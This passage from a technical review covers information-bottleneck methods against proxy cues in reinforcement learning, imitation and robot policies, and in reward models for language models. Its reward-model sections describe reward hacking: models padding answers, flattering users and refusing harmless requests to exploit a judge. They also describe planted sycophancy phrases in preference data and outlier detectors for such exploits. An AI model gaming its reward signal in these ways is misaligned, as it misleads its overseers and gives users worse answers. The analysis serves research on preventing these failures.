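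−I(Z₁;Z₂) + β D(p(z₁|o₁), p(z₂|o₂)),

where both terms also take the previous code and action into account. The first term rewards information common to the two codes. D is a KL divergence averaged over both directions, and it penalizes any difference between the two code distributions. Fan and Li add this loss to an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and train on sequences of 32 steps.

The DRIBO experiments used simulated robots with videos playing in the background. The training videos showed people arranging flowers, and the test videos showed many other activities. DRIBO's returns were on average 25% higher than those of the next best method, and up to 51% higher. Removing the KL term reduced performance substantially, so compression contributed to performance.

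The background videos were unrelated to the correct action even in training, so they are a nuisance rather than a proxy. The two-view argument doesn't fully explain why the agent ignores them. Two crops of the same frame both contain most of the background, so under the method's own assumption, most of the video would count as relevant. A background that did indicate the correct action in training, as grass indicates cows, would also appear in both views.

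### Is the number of remaining steps relevant?

Fan and Li point out that DRIBO keeps information about how many steps remain in a level, while a competing method, IDAAC, is designed to remove it. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) introduced IDAAC in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* because they consider this information specific to each level.

Their example comes from Ninja, another Procgen game. Two levels begin with equivalent scenes, one against a black background and the other against blue. The best action in both is to go right, but an ordinary agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one. Since later rewards count for less, the black level has the higher value. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, the reward of 10 is worth 7.9 at the start of the black level and 6.1 at the start of the blue one.

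A critic can predict these values by learning that black backgrounds are worth more. If the actor shares the critic's representation, as it does in IBAC, it receives this misleading information. A compression penalty might not remove it, because the background helps the critic predict reward in the training levels.

IDAAC therefore gives the actor and critic separate networks. It also trains a third network, a discriminator, to predict which of two moments in the same episode came first from the actor's codes for them. IDAAC trains the actor's encoder to make this prediction as uncertain as possible, which discourages the encoder from storing how far the level has progressed.

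Fan and Li compared the methods on new levels of all 16 Procgen games. DAAC is IDAAC without the discriminator.

| Game | DAAC | IDAAC | DRIBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninja | 6.8 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| Heist | 3.3 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| CoinRun | 9.2 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| BigFish | 17.8 | 18.5 | 10.9 |
| Plunder | 20.7 | 23.3 | 5.8 |

DRIBO beat IDAAC in nine games and lost in seven. Fan and Li explain that DRIBO does better in games whose levels have similar lengths, because the remaining time then means the same thing in every level. Raileanu and Fergus chose the game Ninja to show why information about the remaining time is harmful, yet DRIBO keeps that information and scores much higher there. Fan and Li's explanation doesn't fit Ninja well either, because the two levels in Raileanu and Fergus's example differ in length by a factor of two.

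The comparison can't settle the question, because DRIBO also uses altered images and a memory, which IDAAC lacks. Comparing DAAC with IDAAC better isolates the discriminator's effect. Adding the discriminator raised the score in 12 games and lowered it in two, but usually by no more than the variation between runs. Removing this information therefore seems to help a little, and separating the networks probably accounts for more of IDAAC's success.

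Mutual information alone can't determine whether remaining time is an intended cue or a proxy. Remaining time predicts reward in training, changes predictably, and remains after the alterations that DRIBO makes. Whether it helps on a new level depends on how that level resembles the old ones. IDAAC works only because Raileanu and Fergus decided beforehand that the cue was unwanted. IDAAC would also leave the rule "go right" in place, which is correct at every stage of every Ninja level.

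### Cloned policies that repeat the previous action

In *behavioral cloning*, a network learns to predict what an expert did from what the expert saw. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies a proxy that arises naturally in this setting, the expert's previous action.

One example is a car waiting at a red light. The expert brakes for many steps, then accelerates for many more after the light turns green. A network that receives several recent frames can infer the previous action from the car's motion. If it always repeats that action, it predicts every step in the recorded data correctly except the one when the light changes, but a car it controls will never start moving.

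The proxy fails when the clone drives the car, because the previous action then comes from the clone itself. In the recordings, it came from an expert who was watching the light. Testing on data from the same expert doesn't reveal the problem. Several earlier studies had found that giving a clone more frames improved its predictions of the expert's actions but made its behavior worse.

Wen and colleagues tested whether clones copy their past actions in six simulated robots. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. If clones copy, their actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were for all six robots. For the humanoid, the squared error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. Clones whose actions were more predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn less reward. Some clones of a running robot never started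 to run.

An ordinary bottleneck may well keep this proxy. Suppose the expert brakes half the time and switches between braking and accelerating at 1% of steps. The previous action then provides 0.92 bits about the next one. Suppose also that the traffic light predicts the expert's action only 95% of the time, because the expert also reacts to pedestrians and other cars. The light then provides 0.71 bits. Each takes 1 bit to store, so a bottleneck limited to 1 bit favors keeping the previous action. RPC's sequence penalty would not penalize storing the previous action, because the learned prior already receives it.

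Wen and colleagues instead remove the proxy by name. An adversary tries to work out the previous action from the code, and the encoder learns to make this difficult. Removing everything about the previous action would go too far, since the next action is usually the same. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, aₜ. The encoder then maximizes

H(aₜ₋₁|Z,aₜ),

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the code and the next action are known. Deleting information that the two actions share would not raise this quantity, so the encoder has no reason to do it.

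The method adds a VIB as a secondary component to remove other excess information. The loss is the imitation error, plus β times the usual KL divergence, minus α times the adversary's error. The method significantly improved performance across the simulated tasks. It needs only recordings, not further access to the expert or the environment, but its designer must know that the previous action is the proxy.

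### Blindfolding the demonstrator

Compression can also apply to the demonstrator. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues hid part of the task from human demonstrators but trained the imitating policy on the complete images. Demonstrators who can't see the whole task have to explore, and Zisselman and colleagues argue that exploration carries over to new tasks better than a direct solution.

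Their theorem limits how much reward a clone loses, on average over tasks, compared with the best policy for each task. Leaving out constants and lower-order terms, the loss is at most

RH [ε_expert + ε_fit + √(I(Z;T) |A| log(|A|/δ) / m) + log(|Π|m/δ) / n].

Z is the demonstrator's internal representation and T is the task, so I(Z;T) measures how much information the representation carries about the task. R is the maximum total reward, H is the number of steps, m is the number of tasks, and n is the number of demonstrations of each task. |A| is the number of possible actions, |Π| is the number of policies the clone could learn, and δ sets the probability that the bound fails. ε_expert is the demonstrator's errors, and ε_fit is the clone's errors on the training data.

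Reducing the demonstrator's information to a quarter lowers the third term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. However, a blindfold can raise ε_expert. The theorem builds on the bound by Kawaguchi and colleagues and assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones.

In two Procgen maze games, the blindfolded demonstrators saw only the area immediately around their character. The researchers collected 4,000 successful demonstrations from each kind of demonstrator across 200 levels. The two kinds of clone did about equally well on those levels. On new levels, the clone of the blindfolded players kept improving during training, while the other clone's score declined slightly.

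Blindfolded players took longer routes, averaging 51.6 steps instead of 28.6 in one set of mazes, so their demonstrations contained more data. To check whether this explained the result, Zisselman and colleagues gave the ordinary clone more than twice as many demonstrations, enough to match the total number of steps, but it still overfitted.

They also had people steer a robot arm to insert pegs into holes of matching shape. Some demonstrators saw a mask over the hole, and others saw the whole picture with random noise added. The clones trained on square and star-shaped pegs, then also attempted plus-shaped and elliptical ones.

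| Demonstrator's view | Demonstrator's success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete picture | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Strong noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Very strong noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Masked hole | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The improvement on new shapes is large, and this experiment comes closer than most of the others to breaking a learned shortcut. A cloned policy can learn one movement for a hole that looks square and another for a star, but neither helps with an ellipse. Demonstrators who can't see the hole have to find their way in by touch, which works for many shapes.

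But a blindfold helps only if it changes what the demonstrator does. In the original CoinRun levels, a player who sees only the nearby ground would still run right, so the recordings would not show whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level. Someone also has to choose what to hide and how much, because very strong noise left the demonstrators unable to do the task reliably.

### Bottlenecks in robot manipulation

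Recent robot systems again place the bottleneck inside the cloned policy. Many of them use *diffusion policies*, which start with a random sequence of movements and gradually refine it into a plan. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation*, examined the decoder, which does this refining. In one such system, the decoder has about 250 million parameters, although the scene is encoded in only 64 to 128 numbers. On several tasks, randomly switching off some of the decoder's internal features, or skipping a middle layer, improved an already trained policy.

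They therefore inserted a VIB in the middle of the decoder. It raised the average success rate on all three benchmarks they tried, with two kinds of decoder:

| Benchmark | U-Net decoder | With bottleneck | Transformer decoder | With bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 56.6% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 67.0% |
| Adroit | 68.6% | 73.7% | 70.4% | 73.8% |
| MetaWorld | 63.1% | 68.1% | 64.6% | 67.7% |

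A real robot stacked cups successfully in 87% of 15 trials with the bottleneck and 73% without it, a difference of two trials.

It is unclear how much of this comes from compression. The weight that worked consistently was β = 10⁻⁹, at which a KL divergence of 100,000 nats adds only 0.0001 to the loss. The inserted module also feeds the scene code to the decoder a second time. On four tasks, average success was 63.8% without the module, 66.4% with a version that did not receive the scene code, and 71.6% with the full version, so most of the gain depended on this extra input. In the U-Net, some features also bypass the bottleneck. None of the tests broke a link between a proxy and the correct action.

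*IronMan* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more informative tests. The robot policy uses features from a video-generating model with 5 billion parameters, and these features contain far more visual detail than the robot needs. A small network summarizes them in 36 codes of 32 numbers each, with a VIB penalty on the codes. The researchers trained the policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the scenes in seven ways.

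The penalty did not help when applied directly to the raw video features. Average success was 73.2% with it and 73.4% without. Adding the summarizing network alone gave 74.3%, and adding the penalty to that network gave 79.1%. The gain varied greatly with the kind of change:

| What changed in the test | Summary network, no penalty | With penalty | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 64.2% | 78.3% | 14.1 |
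| Camera position | 54.7% | 64.4% | 9.7 |
| Lighting | 85.2% | 93.4% | 8.2 |
| Layout of objects | 82.8% | 83.7% | 0.9 |
| Background texture | 63.9% | 64.4% | 0.5 |
| Robot | 75.9% | 75.9% | 0.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 93.4% | 92.7% | −0.7 |

The compression penalty helped with changes in noise, camera position and lighting, which all alter how the whole picture looks. It made almost no difference with new layouts and backgrounds. These are better tests of reliance on proxies, because a robot may have learned to reach for a familiar place or rely on a familiar surface. They are still indirect, because the experiments didn't make a background or position indicate the correct action in training and then reverse that link.

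On real robots, the researchers compared IronMan with FastWAM, a policy that also uses video features but has no such bottleneck. After they changed the tabletop, IronMan scored 57 out of 100, down from 91 on the familiar tabletop, and FastWAM scored 6. The two systems differ in more than the penalty, so it may not explain the whole gap. IronMan's drop was steeper on RoboTwin, where it trained only on tidy scenes. It succeeded in 79.4% of trials in similar scenes and 12.1% in randomized ones, where the best competing system reached 13.2%.

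## Compression in reward models for language models

Developers often train a *reward model* to score a language model's answers, because they have no examples to imitate of the best answer to every question users might ask. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A proxy cue can do more harm here than in an ordinary classifier, because training pushes the language model toward answers that exploit it.

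### How a language model exploits its judge

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled with the one a person preferred. It gives every answer a score r and predicts that a person will prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Reinforcement learning, usually with PPO, then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the language model close to the one it started from.

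Answer length is the best-known proxy. People tend to prefer detailed answers, which are usually longer, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. The language model can then raise its score by padding. Typically, scores and quality improve together at first, but later the scores keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Besides padding, *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of refusing harmless requests and ignoring what the user wanted.

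### The InfoRM loss

InfoRM is a reward model with a variational information bottleneck. Miao and colleagues replace the final layer of an ordinary language model with an encoder that produces a code, typically with 128 dimensions, and a small network turns the code into a score. The bottleneck therefore comes after the language model has processed the answer and before the score is computed.

For a preferred answer x₁ and a rejected answer x₂, with codes z₁ and z₂, training minimizes

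−log σ(r(z₁) − r(z₂)) + β [D(p(z|x₁)‖N) + D(p(z|x₂)‖N)],

where N is the usual Gaussian prior. The derivation starts from I(X;Z|Y), the information beyond the preference label, but replaces it with the larger I(X;Z), so the loss is an ordinary VIB loss applied to pairs.

The recommended weight, β = 0.1, is a strong penalty for this task. On new pairs from the training datasets, the reward models pick the preferred answer at most about three times in four, so they have at most about half a bit of information about each preference. A blank code incurs no penalty, so at the optimum the penalty can't exceed what the codes gain in prediction. Dividing half a bit by 0.1 limits the two codes to about 5 bits together, or 2.5 bits per answer. That is very little for describing a whole answer, but enough to indicate roughly whether it is long or short, which takes only 1 bit.

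### Tests against a simulated judge and against GPT-4

Reward hacking can be seen directly only if the true quality of the answers is known. Miao and colleagues therefore simulated human judgment with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, in one version after flipping 25% of the labels. They then trained a language model of 1.4 billion parameters against each smaller reward model.

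With a standard reward model, the gold score fell late in training while the small model's score kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising, with and without flipped labels. InfoRM also held up better on prompts from a different dataset. This is good evidence that the bottleneck delays overoptimization, but not that it removes information about length. The gold judge is itself a reward model, and if it gives long answers higher scores, the simulation treats that as the true preference. Randomly flipping labels doesn't test for length removal either, because it doesn't create a proxy cue.

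In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended the method and tested it on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the reward models on two sets of human preferences collected by Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. GPT-4 then compared the resulting language models' answers, seeing each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost against a standard reward model; the rest were ties.

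| Language model | Helpful prompts, opponent without KL penalty | Helpful, with KL penalty | Harmless prompts, without KL penalty | Harmless, with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5 – 13.9 | 64.4 – 9.9 | 63.6 – 7.6 | 34.9 – 28.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5 – 20.1 | 63.1 – 12.1 | 69.2 – 6.5 | 25.1 – 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5 – 8.6 | 70.5 – 9.1 | 68.6 – 9.5 | 37.6 – 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1 – 13.4 | 62.1 – 14.7 | 69.7 – 5.9 | 29.7 – 37.8 |

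InfoRM won clearly on helpful prompts. On harmless prompts, its large lead mostly disappeared when the opponent had the usual KL penalty, and it lost slightly more often than it won with two of the four models. Miao and colleagues say that reward hacking is most common on harmless prompts and acknowledge that InfoRM still shows some there.

Benchmarks for reward models allow a cleaner comparison because they test the reward model without training a language model against it. On pairs like the training data, InfoRM and the standard model had nearly the same accuracy. On four benchmarks with unfamiliar pairs, InfoRM did better with all four language models. The average gain was between 2.2 and 2.7 points on three of the benchmarks but only 0.7 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors and ignores attractive style. If the bottleneck mainly removed superficial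 cues, one would expect the largest gain on RM-Bench.

### Penalizing answers far from the ordinary ones

Miao and colleagues also use the compressed code during reinforcement learning. They encode answers from the starting model and calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the codes. For a new answer with code z, the *Mahalanobis distance* from the ordinary answers is

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

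This measures distance in standard deviations along each direction. If ordinary codes have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, moving two units adds a distance of 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The language model then maximizes

r(z) − γ D(z),

which discourages answers unlike those of the starting model. A KL penalty constrains the probability of each word, while this one allows any wording whose code looks ordinary.

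Adding the penalty to InfoRM helped most on harmless prompts. With Llama3-8B, the version with the penalty won 43.6% of comparisons against plain InfoRM and lost 17.9%. On helpful prompts, it won 25.8% and lost 20.8%.

The paper also derives the penalty from a cautious form of reinforcement learning that maximizes the worst-case score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the code's dimensions, θ·z, and the data leave some uncertainty about the weights θ. The lowest score that any plausible weights would give is the estimated score minus a constant times a distance of this form, so maximizing it penalizes distance.

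But the proof relies on assumptions that the experiments don't meet. It assumes that the score is a weighted sum, but InfoRM computes the score with a nonlinear network. It also treats the two answers in a pair as independent samples from the starting model, whereas they respond to the same prompt and come from an existing dataset. The derivation makes the penalty plausible but doesn't guarantee that it prevents exploitation.

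### Detecting exploitation with an outlier statistic

The same distance gives a warning signal during training. If ordinary codes are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the code has dimensions. With 128 dimensions, an ordinary answer typically has a distance of about 11.3, and only 1% exceed 13.0. The *Mahalanobis outlier probability* (MOP) is the share of the language model's answers beyond this 1% threshold.

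With a standard reward model, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. To check whether the outliers were exploits, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag answers that were severely repetitive, overcautious or off topic. The flagged answers were consistently outliers across 15 datasets and all four language models. With a standard reward model, using MOP to decide when to stop training gave better results than adding a KL penalty.

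The 2024 version used a different statistic, calculated by grouping the codes into clusters and measuring how far each cluster was from the nearest ordinary answer. In one run, this statistic jumped between training steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared.

MOP has several limits as a measure of reward hacking:

- Before the test, Miao and colleagues transform the codes in a way that makes exploits stand out, and they drop unusual codes from the reference set. The 1% false alarm rate therefore doesn't apply exactly.
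- A low MOP is weak evidence that the distance penalty works, because the penalty directly reduces the quantity that MOP measures.
- GPT-4's three criteria cover conspicuous failures. They don't include flattery, confident errors or an answer that is merely 30% longer than it should be.

It is also odd that the detector works if the code holds only what predicts preference. Euclidean distance hardly separated exploits from normal answers, while Mahalanobis distance separated them clearly. The exploits must therefore differ in directions where ordinary codes vary little, which Mahalanobis distance magnifies. These directions may hold features that compression has almost but not fully removed. If so, the detector works partly because the compression is incomplete.

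### Choosing the penalty weight and the size of the code

Miao and colleagues varied the number of dimensions and β in the 2024 version and got the highest win rates with 128 dimensions and β = 0.1. The number of dimensions should matter less than β, since unused dimensions add no penalty.

The extended version tracks MOP for several values of β. MOP rose sharply late in training when β was below 0.1, but not when it was 0.1 or above. The paper recommends 0.1 rather than a higher value to avoid losing information that people's preferences depend on. Unlike validation accuracy, which favored harmful settings in several earlier experiments, MOP doesn't require labels from the new environment. However, it relies on the starting model's answers being a good reference, so it can't reveal a bias that those answers already share.

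### Does the bottleneck remove length?

Miao and colleagues argue that detail matters to people but "the mere length" does not, so a bottleneck should keep information about detail and discard information about length. They support this with plots of average answer length during reinforcement learning. Language models trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model, on a dozen sets of prompts in the 2024 version of the paper and on two in the extended version. Adding the distance penalty shortened the answers further.

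The argument is correct if length adds nothing to the prediction of the label once the reward model captures how detailed and useful an answer is. But if annotators sometimes choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, length helps predict the label even after accounting for quality. Length also helps if the encoder measures quality imperfectly, as it surely does. A noisy encoder would then keep some information about both quality and length, as in the two-cue example.

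The distance penalty shortened the answers, which suggests that their codes still held some information about length. The penalty depends on an answer only through its code, so it could hardly have had this effect unless the code held something correlated with length. That could be repetition, which people have good reason to dislike, rather than length itself.

The shorter answers have at least two other possible explanations. Language models that exploit a standard reward model often repeat themselves at length, so anything that prevents this collapse will reduce the average length, even if the compressed reward model still gives as much credit for each extra word as the standard one. The compressed reward model may also change the language model less, in which case its answers would stay closer to the original ones in every respect, including length.

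One could tell these apart by keeping an answer's content fixed, varying its length and measuring how the score changes. Average length during training can't separate them. It also isn't clear that the judge, GPT-4, rewarded shorter answers. In one published example, about alternatives to the Chrome browser, InfoRM's answer was the longest of four, and the paper's comment praises its detail. Still, GPT-4's bias toward long answers probably doesn't explain InfoRM's wins, since InfoRM's answers were shorter on average.

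### Naming the bias

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that general compression can't guarantee the removal of any particular bias, because nothing in the objective refers to it. Their method, DIR, leaves the rest of the representation alone and penalizes only information about a bias b that the developer has named. It maximizes

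I(preference; answers) − λ I(preference; b).

For length, b records whether the preferred answer is the longer of the two. This yes-or-no label is easier to predict than the exact word count, and the same format works for other biases.

The first term leads to the usual loss on pairs. To estimate the second, DIR trains a small classifier q to guess b from h, the difference between the two answers' internal representations. The estimate is

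E[log q(b|h)] − E[log q(b′|h)],

where b′ is the bias label of a randomly chosen pair. If h says nothing about length, the classifier does equally well on both, and the difference is zero. In each training step, DIR first improves the classifier and then updates the reward model to make this difference smaller. (The printed loss has the sign reversed, which would reward information about the bias, but the text makes the intention clear.) The method resembles the adversary that removed the previous action from cloned policies, and it also depends on how good the classifier is.

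Li and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the Skywork preference data. On RM-Bench, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.533 for a standard reward model and 0.468 for DIR, the lowest of the methods they compared. Most of the correlation remained even though DIR targeted length. Some of it may be legitimate, if longer answers in the benchmark are also better.

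In the Skywork data, preferred answers average 623 tokens and rejected ones 707, including the prompt. The standard model's preference for length therefore can't come from preferred answers being longer on average. It may come from the model's earlier training or from a pattern within certain kinds of pairs.

Raising λ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs from 47.9% to 64.4%, but reduced it on the easy pairs, where simple heuristics often work, from 88.9% to 74.9%. Both changes would be expected if the reward model had largely stopped using a cue that favors the better response in easy pairs and the worse one in hard pairs. Li and colleagues prefer λ = 1 because accuracy on another benchmark dropped at λ = 10.

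Language models were then trained against each reward model. Llama 3.1's answers to a set of difficult prompts initially averaged 754 tokens. Training with DIR reduced the average to 679, and a Qwen3 model chose the new answers over the old ones 54.3% of the time.

### How InfoRM did in the same comparison

Li and colleagues also trained language models with InfoRM, providing an independent test of the method. The next table reports results on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares answers with those of GPT-4. The length-controlled score adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers. Skywork is a public reward model with no correction for length. PoE and ALBM are earlier methods designed to correct for length.

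| Reward model | Llama 3.1, raw win rate | Llama 3.1, length-controlled | Llama 3, raw | Llama 3, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 29.4% | 13.2% | 10.2% | 3.9% |
| PoE | 26.6% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 3.3% |
| ALBM | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8.9% | 5.1% |
| InfoRM | 25.2% | 11.0% | 5.8% | 3.7% |
| DIR | 31.3% | 19.7% | 9.5% | 5.5% |

InfoRM scored below the uncorrected Skywork model on every measure. The researchers who ran this test were promoting a rival method and may have tuned InfoRM less carefully than its inventors did, but the result does not support the idea that general compression fixes the length problem.

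In this experiment at least, the compressed reward model, InfoRM, seems to have left the language model much as it was, which is one of the rival explanations and would also limit any growth in answer length. Across nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, training Llama 3.1 with InfoRM changed its scores by an average of 0.9 points, up or down, compared with 4.5 points for Skywork and 4.4 for DIR. InfoRM also produced the smallest average change with the other starting model.

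DIR had the highest average on the nine tests, 66.2% compared with 62.8% for the starting model. About three quarters of this gain came from one trivia test, on which Skywork, PoE and ALBM also produced large gains. Without that test, the gain was 0.9 points. Li and colleagues also added their penalty to direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. They report that this raised one average from 53.3% to 60.1%, but the nine scores they list average 56.3%.

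### A planted phrase

The experiment in this field most similar to the colored digits concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one answer in some of the pairs in a human preference dataset. In one version, they changed 80% of the pairs and put the phrase on the preferred answer 70% of the time, so it became a proxy for quality. They then tested the reward models on clean pairs and on the same pairs with the phrase added to the worse answer.

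A reward model that ignores the phrase should be equally accurate on both tests. The table shows how adding the phrase changed accuracy for the versions with 80% of pairs altered.

| How often the preferred answer had the phrase in training | Standard | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +8.4 points | +2.4 | +4.2 |
| 50% | −1.0 | +1.2 | +4.1 |
| 70% | −6.7 | −2.4 | −1.0 |

The standard model had learned to reward the phrase in the last row and to penalize it in the first. InfoRM responded much less in both cases, although its training method did not single out the phrase. Across all nine versions of the experiment, the average size of the change was 3.5 points for the standard model, 1.7 for InfoRM and 3.0 for DIR. DIR was more accurate overall in most versions, but by this measure InfoRM's general compression reduced reliance on the proxy at least as well.

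This is the best evidence that a bottleneck can remove a planted proxy from a reward model, and the two-cue analysis helps to explain it. In the last row, knowing which answer has the phrase provides 0.095 bits about the preference. Recording whether each answer has it takes 1.94 bits, so the gain is 0.049 bits per bit stored, and a deterministic code would drop the phrase at β = 0.1. The content of the answers is far more informative, since a model that is right 86% of the time on clean pairs holds over 0.4 bits about the preference. The proxy was therefore the weaker cue, and compression mostly removed it. Compression should fail when a phrase predicts preference better than quality does, but the experiment doesn't include that case.

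### Formatting and several biases at once

Even a rare cue can strongly affect a reward model. Li and colleagues added pairs of answers with identical text to a dataset of 71,600 pairs. In each added pair, one answer was in bold or formatted as a list and was wrongly labelled as better, so only the formatting could explain the label. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and the list pairs 1.4%. A standard reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

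DIR reduced the preferences to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal 50%. A method designed specifically for formatting did about as well. On a general benchmark, DIR scored 5.3 points lower than the standard model in one category and 6.5 to 8.7 points higher in the other three. Li and colleagues did not include InfoRM in this test.

Developers can target several biases by adding a classifier for each, but the penalties can interfere with each other. With 40% of pairs altered, a standard model was 82.6% accurate when the worse answer had the flattering phrase. Targeting only sycophancy raised accuracy to 88.6%, but targeting length as well raised it only to 84.4%. With 80% of pairs altered, targeting both biases kept most of the improvement from targeting sycophancy alone.

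### What each method has to be told

A developer can use InfoRM without listing biases, but has to choose β and, for the distance penalty and MOP, trust the starting model's answers as a reference.

DIR needs a bias label for every training pair. A program can count words or find a fixed phrase, but flattery usually takes subtler forms, and someone would have to label those by hand or train another model to do it. If that model has its own biases, DIR will remove the wrong information.

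PoE instead trains a second output of the reward model to predict the effect of length, so that the main output can learn the rest. Li and colleagues point out that this works only for biases that can be expressed as a number, and that it isn't guaranteed to separate the bias cleanly from the rest of the reward. ALBM penalizes the correlation between length and score, which measures only linear relationships. A reward model that favored medium-length answers over short and long ones could have a correlation of zero.

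A causal method goes further and requires the reward model to treat groups of answers alike by matching their statistical distributions. The developer has to decide which differences the model should ignore. Li and colleagues warn that matching whole distributions can also erase real differences in quality, but they did not test the method because its code is not public.

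## Intended signals lost to compression, and attempts to keep them

A compression penalty can fail by leaving the proxy in place or by removing the intended cue. The risk of losing the intended cue is greatest when that cue is weak, or when the network learns it slowly and already has a strong proxy. Two research groups have tried to protect weak features while using a bottleneck, but neither tested whether those features were intended cues.

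### Keeping redundant features

Xie and Li (2024), in *Information Retention via Learning Supplemental Features*, argue that models should keep redundant features in case the main ones fail. Their example has six training rows, two of them identical:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | true (two rows) |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | true |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | false |
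| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | false |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | false |

The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2 in every true row and 3 in every false one. A bottleneck can therefore keep the sum and drop x₃ and x₄, although each alone provides 0.46 bits about the label. In a new row with the values 1, 3, 1 and 2, x₁ + x₂ is 4, which never occurred in training, but x₃ and x₄ both indicate "true".

The table alone doesn't determine whether "true" is correct. If the real rule is "false whenever the sum is 3 or more", the redundant features give the wrong answer. Keeping them helps if they are stable cues and hurts if they are proxies, and the six rows are consistent with either case.

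Xie and Li's method, InfoR-LSF, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary VIB for one pass through the data. Its code is the *mainline* representation.
2. In each training example, find the 5% of image patches or words to which the loss is most sensitive, and erase them.
3. Train a second, *supplemental* code alongside the mainline one. Both must predict the label from the complete input, but the supplemental code also pays for any information that the erased version lacks.
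4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each further pass. At test time, average the scores that the two codes give each class.

The supplemental code maximizes

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) − α I(X;Z|X′),

where X′ is the erased input. In practice, the last term becomes a KL divergence between the codes for the complete and erased inputs.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs and IMDB film reviews.

| Data | Training examples | No bottleneck | VIB | InfoR-LSF |
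|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 48.9% | 49.9% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| IMDB | 50 | 66.6% | 68.9% | 75.5% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 88.7% | 88.8% | 89.4% |

With α = 0, the method is a VIB with two codes, and it still scored 73.6% on the 50 film reviews. Most of the gain over the VIB may come from the second code, or from chance, since scores varied by about three points between runs. With β = 0, which removes the compression penalty, accuracy was 71.3%, so compression helped even in a method designed to offset its side effects. On CIFAR-10, removing the penalty slightly improved accuracy at two of the five training sizes.

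Xie and Li set β to 0.00001 in all these experiments, so a KL divergence of 1,000 nats adds only 0.01 to the loss. Because the penalty is so weak, the experiments provide little evidence about what a tight bottleneck discards.

A transfer test gives better evidence that compression loses useful features. Xie and Li trained each model on Yelp reviews, froze it, and fitted a new linear classifier to 1,000 labelled examples from each of seven other sets of reviews. The VIB model did worse than plain BERT on three of the seven. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, plain BERT scored 86.5%, the VIB 83.9% and InfoR-LSF 88.2%. But each classifier learned from the new labels which features to use, so a proxy in the representation would have done little harm.

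### Does the second code find the intended cue?

The features InfoR-LSF recovers depend on which ones the mainline code learned first. If the mainline code learned a small proxy, like the white patch that Adnan and colleagues added to even digits, erasing 5% of the image can remove it. The supplemental code then has to encode something else, which favors the digit. But if the mainline code already encodes the cow, training encourages the supplemental code to encode the grass. And if the mainline code relies on a field that fills half the picture, most of the field remains after the erasure.

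Xie and Li checked that their model uses more of the input by measuring how sensitive the loss is to each pixel. The sensitivity was spread most widely with InfoR-LSF and most concentrated with the VIB. This measure doesn't distinguish pixels of the animal from pixels of the field. They also show one film review in which the mainline code focused on "movie a 1", apparently a rating, and the supplemental code on "made me sick". The second phrase is probably the more general cue, but this is a single example.

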